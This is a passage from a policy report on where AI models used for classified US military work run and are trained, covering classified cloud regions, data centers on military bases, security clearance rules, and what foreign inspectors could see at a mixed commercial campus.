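| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Hosting | Disconnected hardware | Top secret, according to Google |
| Grok for Government | Custom models offered, details undisclosed | GenAI.mil and other government systems | At least Impact Level 5 |

Impact Level 5 covers only unclassified information, so ChatGPT Gov, ChatGPT Mil and Gemini for Government have no documented use with classified information. A government version is also not necessarily more capable than the commercial one. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox.

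### Refusals and the safety stack

Commercial models refuse some requests that are routine in military work. A model may decline to summarize a document marked secret because the document appears to be leaked, or to discuss how a missile works because most people who ask have no good reason to know. A developer can reduce such refusals by training the model further, which changes its weights. The developer can also rewrite the instructions that accompany every request, or loosen the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers.

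The disputed contract text called for OpenAI mission models with "minimal refusal rates" but did not specify which of these methods to use. As The Intercept quoted it, the phrase also set no numerical limit. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so it depends heavily on the requests in the test. A model could refuse almost nothing in a test of logistics questions and still decline to help with mass surveillance. The phrase might have meant only fewer mistaken refusals, but it could also have covered the refusals that OpenAI considers essential.

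The day after the February deal, OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would not supply models with their guardrails off or without safety training, and that it kept full control of its "safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. It said that other developers, which it did not name, had instead weakened their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. These statements support OpenAI's denial that it accepted the phrase, but they are the company's own account of a contract that outsiders can read only in part.

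If OpenAI had agreed to the clause, it could still have used its commercial machines and unclassified examples to train a model that refused fewer requests. That would have changed what the Pentagon could do with the model, but it would not have brought classified information onto the training campus.

The safeguards OpenAI describes could involve the company more deeply in secret work than removing refusals would. To check that the military respects its limits, OpenAI intends to run and update classifiers on the classified system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Someone has to review the requests the classifiers flag, which may be secret. Anthropic had no comparable view of how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had less control but also less need for staff who could read classified requests.

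OpenAI also limited the deal to the cloud and excluded edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as those on drones. The company did not identify the cloud operator or the buildings. Its staff may be able to maintain the safeguards from a government site, but doing so from OpenAI's offices would require secure rooms there.

### How far secret work reaches into the developer's premises

If the government runs an unchanged copy of a model on its own machines, as Los Alamos apparently does with o3, the developer can keep its premises entirely separate from the classified work. The training campus holds only the original model, even if the government's copy later processes the country's most sensitive secrets.

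Fine-tuning the model at the government site changes only the copy there and does not affect the campus. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, specialized set of examples, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. The developer may have to send engineers with security clearances to do the work, or it can supply the tools and let government staff do it. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, the Pentagon may not need the developer at all. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's May 2026 agreement centers on its open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify.

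Classified training data would affect the developer's premises only if the training took place there. The machines that processed the data, the storage, the backups and the intermediate copies of the weights would then need the same protection as any other system that holds classified information. The chips on a training campus share one network, so it would be difficult to secure only a few racks, and the developer would probably have to close off a whole hall.

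Government machines are already large enough for a good deal of training. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need almost four months for 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount used to train the most powerful models of 2024. A machine this size could not train a competitive frontier model from scratch today, but it could fine-tune one. The Pentagon would therefore have little technical reason to bring a modest set of secret documents to a commercial campus. A much larger project, such as training a model by having it attempt millions of secret tasks, might need more chips than a government site could spare.

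### Plans to train on classified data

In 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing training models on classified data with generative AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in data centers accredited for secret work, where staff would combine a copy of a company's model with the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company personnel would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also described the resulting models as separate versions for military use.

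The Pentagon intended to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, and see how well the trained models performed. The Decoder noted that earlier contracts had covered training only for older image-recognition models and only on commercially available data. There are no known reports that a frontier developer has since trained a language model on classified data. The evidence for the plan comes from one unnamed official.

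Vox's account of Los Alamos does not show that anyone has trained OpenAI's weights on nuclear secrets. Vox described the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as "training data for artificial intelligence", but did not say which model was learning from them. The laboratory also builds its own scientific models, and in its announcement it described o3 only as running on Venado.

An accredited data center could be a government building or a secure site run by a commercial cloud company. Either way, the plan keeps the classified data away from the developer's ordinary campus. But a secure data center that had only run finished models would now also train new ones. An agreement to limit training would then have to cover that data center, even though the government would have good reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

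### Whether the new weights would be secret

Executive Order 13526's rule on derivative classification probably covers model weights, although the order does not mention them. Under that rule, new material takes on the classification of any classified information it incorporates, paraphrases, restates or generates in a new form. For example, a summary of a classified report has the same classification as the passages it draws on.

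Weights are less straightforward than a summary because nobody can read a report by opening the file. But models memorize some of their training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it and checking its answers. A model trained on intelligence reports might reveal their contents in the same way, or combine facts from several reports into a secret that none of them contains.

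A security officer would therefore have strong reason to classify the weights at the level of the most sensitive data used to train them. Reversing that decision would be difficult because a reviewer cannot remove secrets from a trillion numbers as they would from a document, line by line. Tests can show that a model reveals a particular secret, but not that it will never reveal any. Weights trained on nuclear weapon designs would also come under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts such information from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

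The classified part of a model can be small. Engineers can leave the commercial model's weights unchanged and train an additional set, often less than one percent of the size, that adjusts the model's behavior. Only the additional weights would then contain secrets. This would make it easier to separate civilian from military work and to replace the commercial model when a better one came out.

Reports of the plan identify who would own the data, but not who would own the resulting weights. The Pentagon and a developer can negotiate ownership of the weights in an other transaction agreement. For inspection, classification would matter more than ownership. A developer that owned classified weights would still need the government's permission to copy them to its own campus or show them to a foreign inspector. It also could not safely train its commercial model on the classified model's answers,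 because secrets might pass into the commercial model.

### What cleared engineers may take back

People can carry knowledge out of a secure site more easily than classified documents, which have to stay in approved places. OpenAI has promised to provide the Pentagon with cleared engineers to help users and cleared researchers to monitor safety. Its cleared staff also advise on how the weapons laboratories use its models. Anyone with a US clearance signs an agreement not to disclose classified information to unauthorized people, and the agreement still binds them after they leave the job.

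The engineers can still bring back general skills and unclassified lessons. Suppose one of them sees a model misread a secret table of radar signals. She can probably tell colleagues without clearances that the model misreads long tables, so that they can train the next commercial version on public ones, but she cannot show them the table or say what the military was tracking. Sometimes the weakness itself may be secret, for instance if an enemy could exploit it.

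The Pentagon wants some of this knowledge to reach the developers. The 2025 agreements, as quoted by The Intercept, allow it to brief them on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The Intercept reported no clause limiting the use of this information in commercial models, though general secrecy rules would still apply. The Pentagon would also benefit from better commercial models, since it buys later versions.

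An office or data center does not become classified because cleared staff work there. An inspector could still enter the building, examine the chips and interview those staff about commercial training runs, although the staff might have to decline questions about their government work. The developer needs a secure place only when its staff want to read or discuss secret material on site. A team of engineers might need only a single room in an office, far from the campus where the company trains its models.

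## The classified cloud regions and military land where the models run

A model that works with secret data has to run somewhere the government has approved, but the Pentagon does not have to own the place. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which operates the Pentagon's networks, sets the rules for cloud companies that hold military data. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a company can host secret work in a Pentagon data center or on its own premises. (SRG stands for Security Requirements Guide.)

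### What the rules require of a building

At Impact Level 6, the Pentagon can share machines with other federal agencies and rely on software to keep each agency's data separate, but all non-federal customers, including state governments, must use physically separate hardware. DISA requires the same separation at Level 5, so dedicated hardware does not by itself show that a site does secret work.

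Level 6 also requires a closed network that contains both the computers that process and store the data and the tools administrators use to run them. Cloud companies normally manage many data centers through shared software, so for secret work they need a second copy that works without any connection to the first. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarizes an earlier edition of the rules, under which the closed network could connect only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information.

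A company that hosts secret work on its own premises needs government clearances for the facility and for the staff who run it. The earlier edition added citizenship restrictions for staff with access to the data. Microsoft says cleared US citizens operate its secret cloud.

DISA's location and separation rules for Level 6 require dedicated infrastructure inside an approved facility, but not a separate building. For a basic cloud service, DISA's list of infrastructure includes the network, the storage, the computers and the software that divides the computers among users, but not the building's power supply or cooling. A company could therefore apparently put secret machines in one locked hall and rent out the next hall to the public, if the government approved the arrangement. A related guide from August 2025, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), repeats the requirement in the same words.

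Companies still have practical reasons to prefer a separate building for classified machines. Guards can watch a single entrance, and technicians who replace parts for commercial customers don't need an escort.

These rules apply only up to the secret level. DoD's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), written for the military offices that use the cloud, refers anything higher to other Pentagon policies, so it sets no physical standard for Level 7. The most sensitive intelligence usually has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which has reinforced walls, alarms and protection against eavesdropping. A SCIF can occupy a whole building, but many contractors have one on a single floor of an ordinary office, so even top-secret work can take place in a closed section of a commercial site.

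### The cloud companies' classified regions

Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, with the sites in each region close enough to back one another up. They run classified regions solely for secret or top-secret government work. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a set of contracts worth up to $9 billion for cloud services at every classification level.

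Amazon built the first such region for the CIA. According to Amazon, it opened in 2014, and the company now has two regions at each classified level. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Oracle runs ten regions for the US government and its customers. That total includes unclassified regions, and Oracle did not give separate counts. Google's best-known classified product is the disconnected hardware described earlier.

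| Company | Secret work | Top-secret work | Frontier models offered or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Two regions, the first from 2017 | Two regions, from 2014 and 2021 | Claude, through Palantir |
| Microsoft | Three regions, announced from 2019 | Since 2021 | GPT-4 and later OpenAI models |
| Google | Disconnected hardware | Disconnected hardware | Gemini |
| Oracle | Some of its ten government regions | Some of its ten government regions | None named |

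Amazon and Microsoft do not publish the addresses of their classified cloud regions. Amazon said in 2021 that its second top-secret region was more than 1,000 miles from the first, and Microsoft says its three secret regions are over 500 miles apart. Neither company, then, has all its classified regions on a single campus, but any one of them could be next to a commercial data center. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* describes Amazon's government regions as physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, which could mean separate sites or separate halls on one campus.

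The list of models is also out of date. Microsoft put GPT-4 on a top-secret network in May 2024 and said by April 2025 that the government had approved its OpenAI service at every classification level. The Pentagon has since removed Claude and signed up eight companies for Levels 6 and 7. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026), some of them were still settling contract details in May, and the Pentagon did not announce when their models would become available. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban, but it is not publicly known whose machines it ran on.

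### Amazon's expansion and the AI Action Plan

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. Both figures cover its top secret and secret regions as well as GovCloud, which is for sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon did not break the figures down by type of region, so the classified share is unclear. Construction was due to start in 2026, but MeriTalk noted that the company had not given locations or a detailed schedule.

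Only government customers can use the new capacity. Amazon promised them tools for training and customizing models as well as running them, along with its own AI chips and Nvidia's. An agency could therefore fine-tune a model inside a classified region, as the Pentagon has discussed doing with its own data. The announcement does not provide for frontier developers to train their commercial models there.

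The Trump administration wants more sites of this kind. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others to work with industry to draw up technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It also urged agencies to make more use of classified computing. The plan said AI would probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data, so the data centers running it had to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states.

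The plan concerned places where models run on government data. Frontier developers have reason to want similar protection for the weights on their training campuses. A campus built to the new standards would suit both government work and training, which might tempt a company to combine them, though the plan does not call for this.

### Commercial data centers on federal land

The government has also offered land to private developers. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could build data centers for frontier AI. Trump replaced that order in July with one directing agencies to speed up permits and open suitable land to data centers.

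The Energy Department chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Oak Ridge and Savannah River also do nuclear weapons work. A commercial data center there would be on the same federal reservation as secret activities, but it could be miles from them and might not do any classified computing.

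The Army has given the most detailed description of a mixed site. In March 2026 it conditionally selected Carlyle, an investment firm, to build a data center on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company, to build one on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would pay for construction and run the sites, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. Bloomberg Government reported in *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) that the leases would last 50 years. The Army would receive computing power in exchange for the land (Nieberg, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, 2026).

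The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Carlyle would use most of the Fort Bliss data center's capacity for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. Army officials wanted about 100 megawatts of computing running by the end of 2027 and expected the complex to need 3 gigawatts by 2029. They did not identify the customers who would rent Carlyle's share.

The full complex is much less certain than the first phase. In *以土地换算力*, a Chinese report from August 2026, 李 put the planned investment at about $2 billion for each of the two projects. Amazon's government plan comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate $2 billion would pay for roughly 50 megawatts. The two figures may not cover the same things, since tenants often buy their own chips, but $2 billion is closer to the price of a first phase than to that of a 3-gigawatt complex.

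In a May letter to the Army secretary, the local member of Congress complained that officials had not finished assessing terrorism risks to the Fort Bliss data center and how to protect the site (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). She had been told that the environmental review should finish by the end of the year. In October, ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* still described the project as planned, and there are no known reports of a signed lease.

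On 19 November the Army invited proposals for nine more bases. Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) reported that this time the Army mainly wants power plants and will reject any data center that comes without one. Its first preference for the data centers is secure facilities that can support classified work, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). Very large centers for AI and scientific computing come second. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) adds that the process should end in leases with an initial term of 25 years.

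| Project | Planned power | Latest known status | Who may use the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's government regions | Nearly 1.3 GW | Construction due to start in 2026 | Government customers |
| Fort Bliss (Carlyle) | 2.5 to 3 GW | Planned, no lease reported | Mostly Carlyle's customers; a secure portion for the military |
| Dugway (CyrusOne) | 1 GW | Selected for negotiations in March 2026; first operation due in fiscal 2029 | Commercial customers; a percentage for the Army |
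| Nine further Army bases | Not set | Proposals due 18 January 2027 | Depends on the proposals |
| Air Force bases in the mainland US and Alaska | Not set | Mostly at the bidding stage in August 2026 | Not settled |
| Four Energy Department sites | Not set | Chosen in July 2025 for private development | Not settled |

The power figures for Fort Bliss and Dugway, and the Army's percentage, come from Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*. None of the commercial data centers in the table is known to be operating.

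A lease on a military base does not make the tenant's computing classified. A company could run an ordinary commercial service at Fort Bliss, although visitors to the facility might have to pass a military checkpoint.

### How classified capacity compares with the largest commercial sites

The companies do not publish how much power their classified regions use, so a comparison of operating capacity has to rely on government machines. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is one of the world's most powerful classified computers. It moved to classified nuclear weapons work in 2025 and draws about 30 megawatts. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimate that in March of that year xAI's Colossus, a commercial training site in Memphis, required about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. The two sites use different chips, so the difference in computation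 is not exactly tenfold, but Colossus was already far larger, and commercial sites have kept growing since.

The gap between planned sites is smaller. Near El Paso, Meta is building a data center that will need 1 gigawatt, and Oracle is building Project Jupiter, a campus that it will share with OpenAI. The Texas Tribune reported that Oracle wants to power the campus with 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. That would be almost twice the power of Amazon's whole government expansion, though Amazon's figure is for computing capacity and Oracle's is for the power plant, which also has to run the cooling.

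Amazon's government capacity will also be scattered. If the company spread it evenly over its six government regions, each would gain about 220 megawatts. That much power could run around 145,000 chips if each used as much power as a chip in Colossus. At the chip speed assumed earlier, they could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2024 in about two days.

That would be far less than the largest commercial campuses have, but plenty for fine-tuning and perhaps enough to train a strong model from scratch. Classified regions have so far seemed suited mainly to inference. If Amazon builds what it has announced, inspectors could no longer assume that a classified region is too small for serious training.

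### Whether training and classified work share a site

There is no documented case of a frontier developer training its models at a site where classified work also takes place. The closest candidate is in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft data centers west of Des Moines, as the Associated Press reported in 2023. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months preparing its top-secret version of GPT-4, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in the state.

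The evidence doesn't show that the site where OpenAI trained GPT-4 became a top-secret facility. Microsoft may have had more than one suitable machine in Iowa, and it could have used the overhauled one to prepare a system that then ran elsewhere. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the 18 months began. Even if Microsoft converted the machine that trained GPT-4, the classified work may have replaced the commercial training instead of running beside it.

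Fort Bliss is better evidence of what the government intends. Army officials have openly described a commercial data center with a secure military portion, and 李 reports that their long-term aim is a campus that combines commercial computing with the processing of sensitive military data. The Army's stated preferences for the nine further bases suggest the same aim. But the Fort Bliss data center does not exist yet, and its commercial tenants might only run finished models or rent out ordinary cloud computing.

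Most of what is known suggests that classified models run at separate sites from commercial training. Amazon and Microsoft built their classified regions years before they had frontier models to put in them. Google can install Gemini in a customer's building, and OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with a very large training site in Indiana, but there are no known reports of an Amazon classified region there. Reporters and local residents have paid close attention to the training campuses in Memphis and in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI's partners built its first Stargate site, but there are no known reports of a classified section at either.

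A lack of reports about secret data halls is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for ordinary construction, because a company has little reason to announce one and the government may forbid it from doing so. Satellite images and power permits would probably not reveal a secret hall either, since it can share a building, power supply and cooling with other halls on the campus.

Some facts that could change the answer are also not public. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI has identified the buildings used for the Pentagon's classified deployments. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has long done secret work for the military in its space business but has not disclosed whether any xAI computing sites have cleared areas.

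If a frontier developer rented Carlyle's part of the Fort Bliss complex to train its next model while the Army processed secret data in the more secure portion, it would be a documented case of both kinds of work in the same complex.

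## How a commercial site acquires security status

A locked hall of classified computers on a commercial campus would come under the National Industrial Security Program, the US system for protecting government secrets held by private companies. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the program's rules. They apply to any agreement that gives a company access to classified information, including contracts, licenses, grants and "other transaction" agreements.

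A company needs a series of approvals under the manual, which has no single status that turns a commercial property into a security site. Some of these approvals cover only one room or one computer system.

### From the contract to the clearance

A contract counts as classified only if the company needs access to classified information to carry it out. The manual defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". The Pentagon can therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a developer's models for unclassified work, such as ChatGPT Mil, without bringing the developer under these rules.

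An agency that issues a classified contract has to specify which information needs protection. The Pentagon does this on DD Form 254, the contract security classification specification. The form also records what clearance the company needs, what level of classified material it may keep on its premises, and where the work will take place. It has one box for companies that will see classified information only at a government site or another contractor's facility, and another for companies that will receive, store and produce it themselves.

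A completed form would show much of what the Pentagon's announcements omit about buildings, but no form for a frontier developer's agreement is known to be public. The form itself is rarely secret. The manual requires versions written for subcontractors to omit classified information except in exceptional circumstances, so a government could probably show one to inspectors to reassure them.

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance; a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The company must be organized under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for its insider threat program all need personal clearances. According to the Defense Security Service's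 *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2015), the company also signs a security agreement with the Pentagon, which has a separate form for divisions and branches.

That agency's successor, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, handles clearances for the Pentagon today. Its *Facility Clearance Roadmap* shows that it issues a clearance only after it has cleared the company's key managers, dealt with any foreign ownership and held an orientation meeting. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a job board's guide, says companies have 20 days to submit their corporate documents and 45 days to submit fingerprints and investigation requests.

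It is less clear how long the government then takes. Undated Department of Defense slides for small businesses give an average of 180 days and say that measures against foreign ownership can take about a year. The guide, however, claims that no official average exists, and the agency declines to give a timeline. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months.

These delays make it harder for a government to keep inspectors out by hurriedly giving a developer a defense contract. The government can sign the contract in a day, but until the campus has a clearance, it has no lawful classified work to protect. The clearing agency can shorten the wait by granting an interim clearance at its sole discretion.

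### Seeing secrets and storing them

Despite its name, a facility clearance is a decision that a company, or one part of it, is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. It does not authorize the company to store that information. Some cleared companies keep no classified material, and their staff see it only at government or other contractors' sites.

A developer may need a clearance even if none of its staff will see classified information. If it is the main contractor and hires a cloud company to run the classified copy of its model, the manual requires both companies to be cleared, the developer at least as highly as the cloud company. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance is therefore not evidence that it kept classified documents in its offices, let alone in a data center.

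A company needs separate approval for any place where it wants to keep classified material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* allows approved safes, vaults and "open storage areas", which are rooms secure enough for the material to stay out on desks or in racks. Servers don't fit in a safe, so a data center would normally need a vault or an open storage area. If the room has a raised floor or a false ceiling, as many data halls do, the company must make sure nobody can get in above or below the walls.

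The government must also authorize the computers, as it must any classified system. A company cannot do classified work on unauthorized servers, even in an approved room.

Intelligence information has stricter rules. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 705*, staff may not even discuss the most sensitive intelligence outside an accredited SCIF, the reinforced room described earlier. Commercial landlords rent out these rooms, and Holland & Knight (2025) advised them on the latest changes to the standards.

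### What each approval covers

| Approval or rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Classified contract | The information listed in the security specification |
| Facility clearance | A company or one of its locations |
| Storage approval | A safe, a vault or a specially built room |
| System authorization | A particular computer system |
| SCIF accreditation | A room, a floor or sometimes a building |
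| Foreign-ownership measures | The company, and sometimes its address |
| Searches of people entering and leaving | Buildings or areas where classified work takes place |
| Government security reviews | Everything the contractor controls |

A company's head office must be cleared to the same level as its most highly cleared location. The government clears each of the other branches only if its staff need access to classified information, and it assesses parent companies and subsidiaries separately. SpaceX must have clearances for its secret space work, for instance, but they would not by themselves clear an xAI data center.

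The best textual argument for a wider reach is the manual's definition of a facility, which includes a commercial structure's "associated warehouses, storage areas, utilities, and components" if they form one operation. A government lawyer could use this definition to argue that a whole campus, with its substation and cooling plant, is a single cleared facility. But the clearance would still only make the campus's operator eligible for access to classified information, and nothing in the definition forbids uncleared people from entering the property.

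Other provisions imply that a cleared site can include areas where no classified work takes place. The manual requires a contractor with classified material to check that nobody removes it, but limits these searches to buildings or areas where classified work takes place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Establishment of Restricted or Closed areas*, a parallel rule for nuclear companies, requires a barrier that stops people in the areas next to a restricted one from entering it, seeing into it or overhearing what happens there.

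The manual also covers people who don't need classified information for their work but could see or hear it because reasonable physical measures can't prevent that. A technician who services commercial servers beside an unscreened display of secret information would therefore come under the rules, and the company would have to get the technician cleared or build a wall.

US government reviewers have the broadest access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, they may arrive unannounced and examine all areas under the contractor's control, including unclassified ones. This right does not prevent anyone else from entering.

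### Foreign owners

The government also worries that foreign investors might use their influence to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work. It considers a company to be under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management in a way that could lead to either result. The required safeguards depend on how much power the investor has.

A board resolution may be enough when a shareholder has no right to a board seat. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, which invested in Anthropic in September 2025, would probably fall into this group unless its investment came with a seat. If an investor can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, the company usually needs a security control agreement, which requires at least one cleared American to join the board as an outside director.

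A foreign owner with effective control can keep a minority of board seats under a special security agreement. The company can then usually see top-secret and other especially sensitive information only if the government decides that this is in the national interest. The owner can avoid this requirement by handing its voting rights to cleared Americans.

A cleared company under foreign ownership generally may not share an address or location with its foreign parent or affiliates. This rule would prevent some mixed campuses, but it does not cover a foreign customer who rents computing in the next hall, or an inspector, because neither is an affiliate. The right to inspect a site also does not give an inspector the power to direct the company's management.

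### Foreign visitors

The rules for visitors depend on what the host expects to disclose. If that includes classified information, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Visits and meetings* applies. For a foreign visitor, the visitor's embassy normally sends the request to the US government. An undated Department of Defense handbook explains that this procedure lets the visitor's government vouch for the person. The US government would be unlikely to accept that assurance from the Chinese government.

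The US agency can approve or deny the visit or, if the visit does not support a US government program, decline to decide. If the agency denies the visit, the company may still receive the visitor but may disclose only information already in the public domain.

That condition would ruin most inspections, because an inspector checking a training limit would want records that the company keeps private. The inspector would do better not to request a classified visit at all. If the inspection covers only unclassified halls, the procedure for classified visits doesn't apply, and under the manual the company can decide for itself whom to admit. (Export controls may still restrict what a foreigner can learn from the equipment there, whether or not the company does defense work.)

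The company must always keep foreign visitors away from classified information. For long stays, it normally also needs a technology control plan, which sets out measures such as distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. Such a plan would cover inspectors stationed permanently at a cleared campus.

The company must not tell a foreign visitor what access the government has authorized or what limits it has imposed. A foreign inspector who was turned away from a door might therefore never learn whether the government or the company had refused entry.

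Foreign nationals work in some of the most secure US facilities. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* includes a chapter on spaces inside US SCIFs for "Second Party" staff, who come from a few close intelligence allies. The government can therefore design a secure site to accommodate foreigners when it wants to, although accommodating an ally's liaison officer is much easier than accommodating a Chinese inspector.

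### A campus with one classified room

Suppose a US developer owns a campus on private land with three data halls of 50,000 chips each. Hall A trains new models and Hall B runs finished ones for commercial customers. Hall C does the same commercial work as Hall B, except in one walled room, where 1,000 chips run a model on secret data for the Pentagon. The halls share a substation, a cooling plant, a fiber-optic connection and a guard force.

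The developer needs facility clearances for its head office and the campus, storage approval for the room, and authorization for the computers inside it. Halls A and B need no approval. The table shows where a foreign visitor could go with the company's consent, assuming the government has set no extra conditions.

| Part of the campus | Could a foreign visitor enter? | What it might reveal about the secret work |
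|---|---|---|
| Halls A and B | Yes | Nothing, if their networks are separate |
| Hall C, outside the room | Yes, probably with an escort | The room's size, who enters it, stray electronic signals |
| The classified room | Only with government approval | The data and what the model does with them |
| Substation and cooling plant | Yes | How hard the room's chips are working, if it has its own meters |
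| Fiber-optic equipment | Probably, with an escort | The volume and timing of encrypted traffic |
| Guard station | The reception area | Alarm records, keys, names of cleared staff |

If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, as estimated for Colossus, the campus would draw 225 megawatts and the classified room 1.5 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the total. Ordinary fluctuations in the commercial halls' power use would hide the room's use from anyone reading the main meter. A separate meter on the room's supply would show when its chips were busy, and someone who compared the readings with the news might connect a surge to a military operation. The flow and temperature of the room's cooling water would reveal much the same information.

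These electricity readings are not automatically classified. Only an authorized government official can make an original decision to classify information, so the developer cannot classify them on its own authority. The contract's classification guidance may cover the system's capacity or hours of use. If it does not, the manual doesn't prevent a visitor from reading the meter.

The ducts and cables that enter the room need physical protection. Federal standards for open storage areas require bars, grilles, sound baffles or alarms on duct openings larger than 96 square inches, roughly ten inches by ten. Secret traffic can leave over the shared fiber if approved equipment inside the room encrypts it first. A visitor at the fiber-optic equipment might then see how much data was moving but could not read it.

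Guards can serve the whole campus without all having clearances. A guard who responds to alarms for an outside monitoring company needs a clearance only if the job includes access to the room or its containers, such as by holding the keys. The company has to keep its alarm records for 12 months. An inspector who asked for the complete guard logs could learn when people had opened the room and how quickly guards responded, so the company would have reason to separate those entries from the logs for Hall A.

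Electronic signals are the hardest to contain. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) notes that computers give off weak emissions through the air and along cables, and that adversaries can intercept them. Engineers reduce the risk with shielding and filters, and they also consider the area around the equipment. US standards call this area "inspectable space" if interception there is impractical or if someone has legal authority to find and remove a listening device.

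If the government counted all of Hall C as inspectable space, it would have good reason to object to a foreign inspector leaving a measuring instrument there. It would have much less reason to object to an inspector walking through with a notebook, or to an instrument in Hall A if that hall was far enough away.

The concern would be greater if the room were a SCIF. Holland & Knight described the 2025 revision of the SCIF standards as the largest since 2010, with major changes to counter radio and electromagnetic threats. The deadline for older rooms to meet the standards is now less clear. In July 2026 the Security Industry Association still gave the end of 2028 as the deadline for all SCIFs. But Cushman & Wakefield, a property consultancy, reports that a memo of 4 May 2026 removed the planning mechanism that many contractors had based that date on. The consultancy expects that new and existing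 rooms will eventually need the stricter protection.

### The same campus on a military base

Suppose the same three halls stood on leased land at Fort Bliss, behind an Army checkpoint. The manual requires contractor staff at a government facility to follow the host's procedures for protecting classified information. The manual would not apply to a tenant that did only commercial work, but the tenant's visitors would still need permission to cross the base.

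A base commander can exclude a visitor without showing that the visitor would come near anything secret. In *Cafeteria and Restaurant Workers Union v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld the Navy's exclusion of Rachel Brawner, a short-order cook at a privately run cafeteria on a naval site in Washington. The Navy said she did not meet its security requirements but gave her no details and no hearing. Federal law also makes it a crime for someone to return to a base after its commander has ordered them to stay out.

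On private land, the company could still admit anyone it chose to Hall A, despite the classified room in Hall C. On a base, the commander could keep inspectors out of Hall A even if the campus had no classified room. The lease could prevent this by placing the data center outside the guarded perimeter, with its own entrance from a public road, or by guaranteeing access to the tenant's guests. The entry rules for the actual Fort Bliss project are not yet known.

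### How firmly the boundary holds

Outside military bases, a contract alone does not make a commercial facility a security site, but how narrow that category stays depends partly on how the government applies its rules.

The government may consider the rest of the site when it approves a storage area. The manual uses the term "security in depth" for several layers of protection, such as fences, patrols and visitor controls, that together would deter or detect an intruder. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Storage* requires extra protection for top-secret material. If that protection is an alarm on an open storage area, guards must respond within 15 minutes if the site has security in depth and within five minutes if it does not.

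If the room in Hall C held top-secret material and its approval relied on the campus fence, foreign inspectors inside the fence could weaken the basis for that approval. The government might then demand escorts or a faster response, or prefer to keep the inspectors off the campus. A developer could reduce this risk by building a room that met the stricter standard without relying on the fence.

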